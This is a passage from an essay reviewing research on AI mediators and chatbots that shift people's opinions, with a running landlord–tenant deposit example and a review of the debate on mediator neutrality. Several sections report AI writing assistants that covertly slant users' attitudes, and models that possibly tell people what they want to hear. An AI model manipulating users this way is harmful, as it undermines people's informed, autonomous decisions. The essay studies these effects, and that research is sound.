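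Spada and Vreeland also randomly assigned some groups a strict rule that everyone must have a chance to speak before anyone speaks twice. In the vote on papers, the rule raised support for the long paper by 17 points, almost as much as a moderator who argued for it did. It had no clear effect in the vote on exams, so the result on papers may be a fluke, or the minority in the exam vote may have been too small to benefit. The rule favours no option in advance, so a mediator with no position could readily adopt it. But if it does help whoever is outnumbered, following procedure is not enough to keep a mediator from influencing the result.

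### What ten minutes with a chatbot does

Most of the evidence on AI comes from people talking one-on-one with a chatbot. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six widely used language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed a policy topic, such as tax reform or how chatbots should behave, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers presented the model as a discussion partner and did not tell it to persuade anyone. The average policy conversation lasted ten minutes.

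About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average person's answer moved by 0.94 points on questions of US policy and by 1.30 points on questions about chatbots. Some of that is noise, since people seldom give exactly the same answer twice, but opinions shifted significantly more than among people who talked about travel. Opinions also converged in Google DeepMind's study of the Habermas Machine.

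A change of opinion is not bad in itself, so Hewitt and colleagues needed a standard for telling good influence from bad. They chose Deliberative Polling, whose participants read balanced briefings and question experts as well as talking in groups. Their reasoning is that people who disagree about tax can still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind. For each of 65 proposals *j*, the test compares two numbers:

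*d*(*j*) = the average change in opinion in an earlier Deliberative Poll

*m*(*j*) = the average change after a conversation with a model

If *m* and *d* tend to have the same sign, the models are moving people in roughly the direction that deliberation does. Hewitt and colleagues found a significant positive relationship between the two on US policy and on chatbots, but none among the people who had discussed travel.

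In a less technical account, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say they would worry about a correlation of zero or below, but don't want developers to train a model to reach a perfect one. A model could move people in the right direction with bad arguments or only one side of the story. It could also give someone better information than the poll did, and a difference from the poll would then be an improvement.

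The resemblance was incomplete. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the Deliberative Polls but was essentially unchanged after the conversations with AI. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this. Spada and Vreeland raise another possibility, that professional moderators trained in conflict resolution prefer consensus and unintentionally encourage it. That could help explain why discussion groups without moderators tend to become more extreme, while moderated Deliberative Polls don't. If moderators do encourage consensus, the polls used as the standard for legitimate influence already include some of the moderators' own influence.

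A developer could adapt this test to mediation. It could compare how far landlords and tenants change their offers after talking to an AI mediator with how far similar people change theirs after an afternoon with a housing adviser and past tribunal decisions. If the adviser usually led tenants to ask for more and the AI led them to ask for less, the developer would need to explain the difference.

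Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how the six models changed people's views. Kroner Dale and colleagues call this encouraging, but it is less encouraging if the models share a mistake.

### An AI that mostly asks questions

A cautious designer might let the mediator ask questions but make no claims. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reports two experiments with 5,000 participants in which an AI did roughly this. The AI prompted people to set out the arguments for their own position on a contested issue, which the paper calls Socratic dialogue. Other participants wrote down their thoughts alone, or used an AI that helped them manage their emotions or corrected their grammar.

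People with extreme views on gun restrictions linked to mental health became more moderate after the Socratic dialogue than people in the comparison groups. In the other experiment, which covered abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification, people with extreme views also became more moderate, gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effect was largest on abortion, where Democrats and Republicans already agreed most. It was concentrated among people who were unsure of their opinions, inclined to follow political leaders, or seldom in contact with the other party. After a month, only some of the change remained.

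The transcripts suggest that people moved because they considered other perspectives more, and their arguments did not get better. They also felt as much in control as people in the comparison groups did. The paper presents this as a sign that the method preserves autonomy, but people who had not noticed the influence would also feel in control.

Moderating the parties' views is probably a good result when two neighbours are shouting at each other. In the deposit dispute, it depends on who is right. If the tenant left the flat spotless and is owed the full £1,200, a few questions that make the tenant less sure could cost them several hundred pounds. An AI whose questions reliably move people towards the middle therefore favours compromise in practice, even if it never states an opinion. Withholding its opinion removes its endorsement, which may be a large part of a mediator's influence, but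 its questions, summaries and rules can still influence the parties.

### Whether people can discount a slant they know about

Spada and Vreeland recommend telling participants that a moderator may influence them, because older research on persuasion found that a warning helps people resist. The experiments with AI give this advice mixed support.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University report two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty. Some had an AI assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side, and most of them did not notice the slant. In the experiment with 1,097 people, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think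 about important topics*, the researchers had measured opinions weeks earlier, and people without the slanted assistant did not shift. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

Noticing a mediator's bias unaided may not help people resist it much. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes two experiments in which people discussed political topics or divided up a budget with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, without knowing which. Their opinions and budgets moved towards the model's bias, even when it ran against their own party. People who recognised the bias moved just as far as others. Those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

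DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) report the most encouraging result for disclosure in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view without making anything up. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party's sources. The strongest version of this text added facts about the political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

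Without a warning, people's belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller effect (confidence interval 16% to 40%). The milder warning reduced the effect by 23%. Both warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a general notice that AI systems can be biased, which is a reason to doubt the value of common chatbot disclaimers. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, so they had not simply stopped listening.

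Almost three quarters of the effect survived, and it isn't clear whether that is too much or too little. ChatGPT was arguing for the expert consensus and had been told to be truthful, so many people may have been discounting good information. They had learned that the system leaned against their party, but not whether this particular argument was slanted, or by how much.

The deposit dispute shows why a discount of this kind is a poor correction. Suppose a landlord expects a tribunal to award the tenant £400, and the mediator estimates £900. If the landlord moves four fifths of the way towards any estimate they trust, they would revise their figure to £800. A warning that cuts this £400 increase by 28% leaves the landlord at £688, which is right only if the mediator's estimates usually run £140 too high. The right figure would be £800 if the estimates are accurate and £560 if they usually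 run £300 too high. People in these experiments were not told how large the slant was, but a developer could tell the parties after testing a mediator on decided cases.

People may also do better when they can check the AI's work. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images by whether dark or light cells were more common, and the AI gave wrong advice on one kind of image. While participants could see the advice, a warning made little difference. Those who had read it got 32% of those images wrong, compared with 35% for those who hadn't. Afterwards, people who had read the warning repeated the error on 15% of such images, compared with 24% for the others. Participants could look at the cells again, just as a landlord can look at a receipt again, but a landlord has no easy way to check a mediator's sense of what is fair.

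Mediators also draft text, and a party may approve of the slant in a draft. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote political paragraphs with and without AI. Readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI thought the writers were more opinionated and more competent when they had used it. The writers objected to many such distortions, yet still preferred the AI's version after learning about them. Other readers found the writing more persuasive when the AI had distorted it more. An AI mediator that tidies up a tenant's account of the dispute could therefore mislead the landlord by making the tenant seem surer than they are, even with the tenant's full consent.

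All of these experiments tested people one at a time, whereas parties to a mediation can point out the mediator's slant to each other. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes a language model assigned to play devil's advocate in groups where some members have more power than others, so that people with minority views feel safer speaking up. The study examines whether members voice their opinions and how satisfied they are, not how well a group can discount a slant it knows about.

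Who makes the disclosure also matters. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the researchers issued the warning, and it read like an accusation. If a mediator itself told the parties that its estimates tend to favour tenants, they might take this as a sign of honesty and trust it more. Where moderators have a strong interest in the outcome, Spada and Vreeland suggest using several with opposing views. They cite research by Dennis Chong and James Druckman showing that opposing ways of framing an issue can cancel each other out. With one AI mediator on each side of the deposit dispute, the landlord would hear the best case for £900 and the best case for £400, and would not have to guess how much to discount either.

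## Whether people accept AI mediators as impartial, and whether they then agree

A party who believes a mediator is impartial has less reason to discount what it says. Software might seem to have an advantage because it has no friends among the parties, but people may also hesitate to trust a system whose workings they cannot see. The best-known evidence that they will trust such a system comes from Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine.

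### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

In the published experiments, the machine worked with groups of up to five people, who did not talk to one another. Each group considered a question of public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the machine looked for a statement that its members could endorse. The process took about 15 minutes per question:

1. Each participant writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
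2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and writes a set of candidate statements for the group, for example 32 of them.
3. A reward model, trained on earlier participants' preferences, predicts how each member of the group would rank the candidates, judging by that member's own paragraph.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots. The participants then see the leading candidates, rank them for real and write critiques of the winner.
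5. The machine generates new candidates from the opinions and the critiques, and holds another simulated vote. The participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The simulated vote can use the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. Suppose the reward model predicts that three members of a group will rank three drafts in the order A, B, C, and that the other two will rank them B, C, A. Draft A wins because it beats each of the others by three votes to two.

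The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and found that the simulated vote contributed most to how highly groups endorsed the result. Much of the machine's success therefore comes from predicting what people will accept, so it is impartial only if it predicts equally well for everyone. If the reward model wrongly predicts the preferences of a participant who writes in dialect or struggles to express an opinion, the machine counts a vote that this person would not have cast.

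Nobody tells the machine to favour one answer to the question, although a view could still enter through its training.

### What participants thought of the statements

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2024. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Participants consistently preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to the paper's summary, which Pearce quotes in *What if everybody argued at the same time?* Outside judges also rated the machine's statements higher for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. Participants tended to see the machine's statements as less biased too. The human mediators were people playing that role for the experiment, so a trained professional might have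 done better.

Group members' views on the question moved closer together. This did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. In surveys afterwards, most participants felt they had influenced the outcome, and very few felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

The first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers. The statements revised after the critiques gave minorities more than their share, possibly because the people disappointed by the first draft had the most to criticise. This would be a bias in a summary of public opinion, but a group that wants everyone to sign may have to give extra attention to whoever has not yet agreed.

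The method would need changes before it could settle the £1,200 deposit dispute. With one landlord and one tenant, a draft can beat another only if both prefer it. The simulated vote could remove a draft that both dislike, but it could not choose between a payment of £700 and one of £900. The method also relies on people describing their opinions sincerely. Participants who were asked about the voting age had little to gain by exaggerating, but a tenant bargaining over a deposit has a reason to do so. Participants were also asked only to endorse a paragraph, which is much easier than giving up £300.

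### Whether the trust rests on a misunderstanding

People might rate the machine's statements as fair because the statements are fair, or because they assume a machine cannot take sides. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised the second possibility in a letter in *Science* in May 2025. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* summarises their argument that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand its design choices, such as how it ranks statements and how its developers tuned the model. Cohen and Kugelberg call for research on how these perceptions affect the results.

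In passages that Pearce quotes, Cohen and Kugelberg point out that different voting rules can pick very different winners from the same ballots, and that changing the model's parameters would change which statements it selects as most representative. In the group of five, for example, the Schulze method chose draft A, the favourite of the three. A rule that gives two points for each first place and one for each second place would choose B, by seven points to six, and B is the only draft that nobody ranks last. A single wrong prediction can also change the winner. If one of the three actually prefers B to A, B should win under the Schulze method as well.

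Here the Schulze method picks the majority's favourite and the points rule picks a compromise, though neither rule is prejudiced against any participant. Someone who thinks the machine simply reports what the group believes will not realise that its designers had to choose between the two rules.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, takes the worry further in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, arguing that people who regard a statement as neutral because an AI wrote it may examine its content less carefully. Sætra also objects that the study measured agreement but not whether participants came to respect or understand one another, so the machine might have found wording that left the disagreement unchanged. This second objection would matter a great deal for divorcing parents, but less for a landlord and tenant disputing a deposit,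 who may never need to deal with each other again.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* offers some evidence on whether people assume that machines are neutral. Researchers had people discuss conspiracy beliefs about health with a language model, which they presented to some as an AI and to others as a human. Those who saw the AI label thought the model was less neutral, by about half a standard deviation, and more of a threat to their freedom to think as they liked. Within this group, however, people who more readily assumed that machines are objective also saw the model as more neutral. Cohen and Kugelberg's suspicion could therefore be right about some users but not about the average one. The model was meant to change people's minds, which may have made the AI label more alarming than it would be on a mediator.

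The comparison in *Science* cannot separate the two explanations by itself, because the machine and the human mediators wrote different statements. If participants could tell which statements were the machine's, their ratings may partly reflect what they think of machines. If they could not, this objection does not apply to the ratings of individual statements, though participants could still misunderstand how the system chose among its drafts. Sætra suggests testing whether people judge identical statements differently when they are told the statements come from an AI rather than a human, which would isolate the effect of the label.

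Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found no statistical relationship between any bias in the machine's statements and changes in participants' beliefs, which partly answers the fear that misplaced trust changes people's minds. The machine's developers could also give people better grounds for trust by publishing the voting rule, showing each participant the ranking the model predicted for them, and letting the participant correct it. A tenant who is shown a predicted preference for £700 and a reference over £900 without one can judge whether the prediction is right, even if they have never heard of the Schulze method.

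### What people expect of an AI they have not tried

Participants in the *Science* study had already agreed to take part in research. Members of the public deciding whether to join an AI-run discussion are more doubtful. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people chosen to match the adult population of Germany. Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public discussion, drawn at random from a list of twelve. In three of the descriptions an AI did the task, and in the other three humans did. After each description, people said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the process on points such as whether it was fair and whether they trusted it.

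They were less interested when an AI did the task, by 0.30 points, and rated the quality of the discussion 0.29 points lower. These differences are modest, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call the drop an "AI penalty". People particularly disliked the idea of an AI summarising contributions, structuring arguments or combining opinions, which is what the Habermas Machine does. They minded AI fact-checkers much less.

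The penalty was larger among people who worried about AI's effects on society, and small or absent among those who saw large benefits in it. It was also smaller among people who thought that an AI could have a sense of humour, a unique personality, consciousness or a sense of morals. By the study's estimates, someone one standard deviation above average on this measure had about half the usual reluctance to take part. One would expect the opposite if people accepted AI moderators mainly because they saw them as machines with no views. This is a correlation, so it does not show that giving a mediator a personality would make anyone more willing to accept it, but it is a reason to doubt that an AI mediator must seem to lack personality and views to be acceptable.

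Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge that their respondents only read about these systems, and that using one might make people more supportive. They also argue that most people will be in the same position when they decide whether to take part. A tenant offered AI mediation by email has to accept or decline before finding out how it treats people. If those who distrust AI mostly decline, satisfaction scores from those who take part will overstate how widely the mediator is accepted.

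A small study of preparation for negotiations fits the idea that experience helps. In the first study reported in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 20 people prepared with an AI mediator and 18 with a human one. Average trust rose by about as much for the AI (from 2.80 to 3.47) as for the human (from 3.09 to 3.73). Trust in the AI was lower both before and after, but with so few people, that gap could easily be chance. The human mediators also made people significantly more confident about negotiating, while the AI did not.

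### When the moderator is software

Two larger experiments measured how people reacted to software after a real discussion. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, reports on one of them, a Citizens' Parliament in Finland that followed the Deliberative Polling model. In groups of about ten, 671 people discussed four proposals about drugs and fuel prices. The organisers randomly assigned them to meet in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online with automated moderation.

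Opinions moved in the same direction in all three settings, towards a more liberal drug policy and greener fuel prices. Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* quotes Kimmo Grönlund, one of the researchers, as saying that the setting did not seem to have a significant effect on participants' opinions or their experience of the discussions. Almost all participants considered the event a success.

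This is good news for organisers who cannot afford hundreds of human moderators. It does not show that automated and human moderation are equivalent, because with groups of roughly 220 people, the researchers could have missed a difference of several percentage points. The participants also had little reason to suspect the software of bias, because they were not asking it who was right and it did not have to draft anything for them to sign.

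Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a system that did contribute to the substance. Their ArgumentBot joined groups of four or five people in the UK for ten-minute discussions about whether to use AI in healthcare. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model identified which arguments nobody had mentioned, picked one at random, and asked the group whether they had considered it. This procedure is not biased toward either side unless the list is.

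The first experiment had 1,786 participants and the second 2,611. In the second, the bot appeared in different groups as "Alex", "Alex (Moderator)", "Alex (AI Participant)" or "Alex (AI Moderator)". Its effects, in standard deviations compared with groups that had no bot, were as follows:

| How the bot appeared | Number of different arguments each person made | How representative the discussion felt |
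|---|---|---|
| Moderator | +0.23 | −0.19 |
| AI moderator | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Participant | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| AI participant | +0.06 | −0.15 |

Telling people that the moderator was an AI did not significantly change the number of arguments. Vuk and colleagues contrast this with the penalty that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found among people who had only read about AI. This was a demanding test for the bot, because participants might well have suspected an AI of having an interest in whether hospitals use AI. However, the estimated benefit was about a third smaller with the AI label, so the experiment does not rule out a modest penalty.

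The moderator did make the discussion feel less representative, by the same amount with either label. In the second experiment, people in groups with the bot also felt that participants had a less equal chance to contribute, although the bot did not change how evenly they actually shared the discussion. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's arguments often did not fit what people were talking about, and that the experts' list left out fringe opinions. Participants can evidently feel that a process serves them badly even when interventions are chosen at random, so an AI mediator that interrupts a tenant to raise a randomly chosen point about carpets may lose the tenant's goodwill even if it is neutral.

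### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

Nobody in these discussions had to give anything up. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) came closer to real mediation. In that study, 164 Americans played an online seller in a dispute with an unhappy buyer. The buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believes the wrong one arrived and wants a refund. The seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, so they have to settle the refund, both reviews and any apologies.

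Each seller first divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each mattered, and could earn up to $3 extra by getting what they valued. Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human one and some had none. The human mediators were untrained workers from the same recruitment website. Both kinds of mediator had the same instructions and could see how each side had divided its points, which a real mediator would have to find out in caucus. After every message, a small language model rated the need for the AI to step in from 1 to 10, and if the score was above 7, a larger model wrote to the parties.

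OpenAI's GPT-4o played the buyer in every dispute, because many human buyers don't get angry and the researchers wanted quarrels that needed a mediator. The results may therefore not carry over to disputes between two people.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 (47%) |
| None | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Human | 50 | 29 (58%) |

The differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.53), so the experiment does not establish whether AI mediation produces more agreements. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the AI and human mediators runs from 30 points in the AI's favour to 8 points against it. If the true difference were the 11 points observed, a study would need about 340 disputes with each kind of mediator to have a good chance of detecting it.

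The AI did seem to calm the sellers. Another language model scored the emotions in their messages from 0 to 1, and the average for negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before the AI's interventions to 0.18 just after. It did not fall significantly after the human mediators' messages. People often cool down after an outburst anyway, so Hale and Gratch also looked at the moments in unmediated disputes when the AI would have stepped in, and found no significant fall. The score is rough, however. It combines anger, fear and sadness, and the model's ratings agreed moderately well with people's on anger but hardly at all on fear and sadness.

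The mediators differed most clearly in what they proposed. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Human mediators tended to say that both sides would have to compromise, whereas the AI set out specific packages. The buyer put 57 points on getting a refund and 14 on keeping the bad review up. A seller who cares more about the review than the money can therefore gain by offering a refund if the buyer removes the review.

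Hale and Gratch measured how much room there was for such exchanges by comparing the two sides' lists of points:

potential = 1 − (**b** · **s**) / (|**b**| |**s**|)

Here **b** and **s** are the points that the buyer and the seller assign to the four issues. The result is 0 if both divide their points the same way, and rises towards 1 as their priorities diverge. It is about 0.08 for a seller with average priorities, and about 0.59 for a seller who puts 70 points on removing the buyer's review and 10 on each of the other issues.

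Where this potential was high, sellers scored significantly more points with the AI than with a human mediator. The two sides' combined points were also higher, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). Hale and Gratch score a dispute that ends without a deal as zero, so some of the gain may come from more deals rather than better ones.

The AI was told to be neutral and to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement, but Hale and Gratch point out that it behaved more like an evaluative mediator because it kept suggesting solutions. That does not necessarily mean that it had a view of the merits, but its choice of packages could still favour one side. The paper prints two of the AI's messages, each offering two options, and in all four options the seller gives a full refund, a partial refund or store credit. The average seller cared most about avoiding a refund. Two messages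 are too few to establish that the AI favoured the buyer, and this buyer would be hard to satisfy without some money. But they do show why telling a mediator to be neutral does little to ensure that the terms it proposes favour neither side.

The study provides no direct evidence on whether people accept an AI as impartial, because the sellers didn't learn which of the others were AI until afterward.

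### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares the three stances, and no published experiment seems to have varied only what an AI mediator says about its own position.

The closest study is *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which 83 participants prepared with a chatbot before discussing a social issue with another person. One version always opposed their arguments, another always supported them and a third was balanced. People changed their opinions more after talking to the opposing chatbot, but trusted it less. Those who had the supportive chatbot were more agreeable towards the other person afterwards. This suggests that a mediator faces a choice between being trusted and getting a party to reconsider. But the chatbots prepared one person at a time, and the opposing and supportive ones based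 their positions on what that person believed. The chatbots also argued differently throughout, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having an opinion from the effect of arguing for it.

Song and colleagues' design could be adapted to the deposit dispute. The mediator would open by telling one group of landlord-tenant pairs that it has not assessed who is right, a second that it has formed a view but will keep it to itself, a third that the landlord has the better case, and a fourth that the tenant does. The model that writes the later messages would not be shown this opening. Its messages could still differ between groups, but any difference would come from what the parties wrote. For example, a landlord who has heard that the mediator favours the tenant may write more angrily.

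A single system could not make all four statements truthfully, so the researchers would have to deceive some participants and explain this afterwards. They would also need many more disputes than Hale and Gratch had. They would need about 390 in each group, or roughly 1,550 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the settlement rate from 50% to 60%.

The researchers should ask the landlord and the tenant separately how impartial the mediator was, because an average could hide a difference between them. If the mediator said it favored the tenant, the tenant might rate it as fairer and the landlord as less fair, leaving the average unchanged. The settlement rate could also stay the same if tenants held out for more while landlords gave in sooner, so the researchers would have to record how much each landlord paid as well.

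## When withholding a view becomes evasion

A mediator that openly declines to share its view is being honest, but it can still fail the parties if they need that view to decide. It becomes evasive when it avoids a question it ought to answer, either by being vague or by treating a one-sided matter as balanced. Which questions it ought to answer depends on what a mediator owes the parties, and two American academics disagreed about that in the *Vermont Law Review* in 1981.

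### Susskind and Stulberg

*Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem* (Susskind, 1981) examines three disputes over a dam in Washington State, a Massachusetts power plant's switch from oil to coal, and a water project near Denver. The mediators in all three worked hard for terms the participants would accept and gave little attention to anyone else. The Denver agreement might one day leave residents short of water, but water users had no chance to choose representatives.

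Susskind concluded that environmental mediators should care about more than the parties' satisfaction, including the effects on poorly represented groups, any shared gains the parties had missed, long-term and spillover effects, and the precedents an agreement sets. Susskind also held that a mediator should care whether the result is "just and stable", but conceded that mediators who intervene for these reasons may struggle to appear neutral and keep the parties' trust.

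Joseph Stulberg, a law professor and mediator, replied in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation* (1981) that this was not mediation. Parties tell a neutral mediator their priorities and the trade-offs they would accept. They would say less to someone like Timothy Wirth, the congressman who mediated the Denver dispute after publicly backing one side's position. They might also suspect him of arranging the agenda to suit that side. Stulberg also doubted that a mediator could speak for absent people without knowing who they were or what they wanted most. He added that no one had authorised the mediator to block a deal the parties accepted.

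Stulberg's neutral mediator may still explain a statute or tell a party that its demand is unobtainable. In one example, a mediator privately tells a union that most of its members already get 33 days off in a 240-day working year, and that the employer will concede little on vacations. But the mediator should not call any proposal reasonable or fair. If the parties agree on something like a racially discriminatory hiring policy, the mediator should press them on whether it is legal, whether the people they represent will accept it, and whether it serves their own interests. If they persist, the mediator may withdraw, but as a matter of personal conscience rather than as part of the job.

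An AI mediator can't easily separate the individual from the job, because the company that runs it decides in advance when it should stop. Stulberg leaves that decision to personal conscience, but with an AI it becomes a policy of the service, and the parties can reasonably ask to see that policy before they begin.

The two men met again on a 2011 panel, which Mayer, Stulberg and colleagues (2012) published as *Core Values of Dispute Resolution*. Susskind now described remaining impartial while asking leading questions, such as whether a group absent from the talks should review the draft. Stulberg asked what he would do about a fourteen-year-old whose parents were divorcing. Susskind would suggest that someone independent speak for the child, but if both parents refused, his only way to insist would be to leave. So in practice both men would ask hard questions and might walk out, but they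 still disagreed about whether a mediator is responsible for the wisdom of the result.

Susskind's concern about precedents also applies to small disputes if one system handles enough of them. If an AI mediator lets certain charges pass, landlords may come to treat them as the normal rate, even though no tribunal has approved them.

Stulberg's later article, *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?* (2012), defends neutrality with a case about rent. A tenant stops paying because the landlord painted the flat white instead of the promised dark blue. A mediator who says this is no legal excuse for not paying and moves on to a payment plan is impartial, since they would tell any tenant the same. But Stulberg thinks the mediator is no longer neutral, because they have decided that the outcome should follow the law. The parties might have preferred another deal, such as letting the tenant repaint the flat.

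However, the same article makes informed decision-making one of six conditions for a just mediation. One of Stulberg's examples of apparent injustice is a tenant who settles a claim over a deposit without knowing that the law entitled her to three times the amount. So even on Stulberg's view, neutrality about the outcome does not excuse a process that leaves a party without adequate information.

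### Is neutrality impossible?

Cobb and Rifkin (1991) argue in *Practice and Paradox* that neutrality depends on how people talk in a session, and especially on how the mediator manages their stories. They taped more than 30 community mediation sessions in western Massachusetts and interviewed 15 mediators. In 24 of 30 cases, the second person to speak simply denied or rebutted the first person's story. Garcia, Vise and Whitaker (2002) explain in *Disputing Neutrality* that the first speaker claims to be right and presents the other party as wrong, and the mediator unwittingly reinforces this by organising the session around the issues the first speaker raised.

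In the £1,200 deposit dispute, the mediation is about a landlord holding on to someone else's money if the tenant speaks first, and about a damaged flat if the landlord does. Somebody has to go first in a joint meeting, so the mediator can't entirely avoid influencing how the dispute is framed.

The count of 24 in 30 doesn't show how much speaking order changes settlements. The first speaker is often the person who brought the complaint, and someone accused of wrongdoing will probably deny it whether they speak first or second. Researchers would need to assign the order at random to separate the effect of speaking second from the effect of being accused. A mediator can reduce the effect of speaking order. Adri, the AI mediator described earlier, takes each party's account privately before the two exchange summaries, so neither has to start by answering the other. A system that writes a joint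 summary could choose at random whose account comes first.

Izumi's *Implicit Bias and the Illusion of Mediator Neutrality* (2010) also opens with a dispute over a carpet. A white carpet cleaner in Michigan wanted the remaining $500 of his fee from a couple of Asian descent, who said their flooded basement carpet had not dried as promised. He blamed them for closing the basement door. They said they had closed it only briefly, while preparing food. The two mediators, both white, remarked to each other that the couple had failed to keep the door open. They did not explore the point in their private sessions with the parties, and ended the mediation without an agreement in less than an hour.

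Izumi, who was observing, wondered whether race had affected their judgment. Of three mediation academics who heard the story, one suggested incompetence, another suggested time pressure, and the third suggested an ordinary decision about whom to believe, though he or she allowed that race could influence such a decision. A single session can't show which explanation is right. Izumi's broader argument relies on research into implicit bias, the automatic association of social groups with particular traits, which can affect people who sincerely want to be fair.

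The word "illusion" suggests that no mediator can be neutral, but Izumi also urges mediators to take concrete steps to reduce their bias. That advice makes sense only if some mediators can be less biased than others. Mayer (2012), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Neutrality*, likewise argues that mediators cannot behave with complete neutrality, because whatever they do or leave undone affects the parties differently, but he still considers it worth aiming for. He also warns that mediators who notice their sympathy for one party may overcompensate and treat that party worse.

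These arguments show that no mediator can be perfectly neutral, but not that all mediators fall equally short. An AI mediator that promises to be "completely neutral" would therefore mislead the parties. It could instead make narrower promises that someone can check, such as that it has not estimated an award or that it chooses at random which party's account comes first.

### Declining to answer and denying there is an answer

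Suppose the mediator has estimated that a tribunal would award the tenant £900, and the tenant asks how much that would be. It could reply in any of these ways:

- "I have an estimate and will not give it unless you both ask." This is withholding.
- "I have no view." This is concealment.
- "It depends on many factors." This is true, but the tenant will probably conclude that the mediator has no estimate.
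- "Some tribunals side with landlords and some with tenants." This is also true, but it makes the case sound like a coin toss when the mediator expects the tenant to get three quarters of the money.

The last two replies are evasive, and a check for false statements alone would miss both. Anthropic's rule against deliberate vagueness covers "It depends on many factors." Its constitution for Claude also rules out creating a false impression through technically true statements or selective framing, as well as false balance where the evidence is clear.

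The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec went further and, by default, barred a model from misleading a user by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The £900 estimate would certainly change the tenant's understanding. A mediator should therefore withhold it only if it told both parties beforehand that it would do so and both accepted this.

These rules also prohibit some things that human mediators do. Stulberg imagines a party that tells the mediator in confidence that its members disagree about one of their demands. The mediator then urges the party, in front of everyone, to drop the demand, so that it can give way without revealing the disagreement. The other side will naturally assume that the mediator is sincere. An AI mediator that follows its developer's honesty rules could invite each side to drop its least important demand, but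 it couldn't pretend to believe that the divided party's demand should be dropped.

The five cases below assume that the mediator has the £900 estimate and told both parties at the start that it would not volunteer the figure.

### A party misstates the law

The landlord tells the tenant that the law allows him to charge for a new carpet, regardless of the old one's age. The mediator can withhold its estimate and its opinion of this carpet, but it must correct the statement. It should do so in front of both parties, because the tenant heard the mistake too. It can explain that a landlord usually cannot charge for ordinary wear, cite a source, and add that the parties still have to work out how the rule applies to their carpet.

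Repeating the landlord's claim in a summary without comment, as if it were an agreed fact, would deceive the tenant. Describing the rule as a matter of opinion would be false balance. Stulberg wants mediators to be strictly neutral about outcomes but also expects them to explain what a statute means when necessary, so both sides of the 1981 debate should accept the mediator correcting the claim.

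### "What do you think is fair?"

A tenant who asks an AI mediator how much the landlord should pay may mean what a tribunal would award or what a decent landlord would pay. The mediator should find out which, because it may have an answer only to the first question. It can keep either answer to itself, but if it has an estimate and the tenant asks whether it does, it must say so, explain why it isn't sharing the estimate, and tell the tenant how to get an independent one. Replying that software has no opinions would deceive the tenant, even if the designers meant the reply as modesty.

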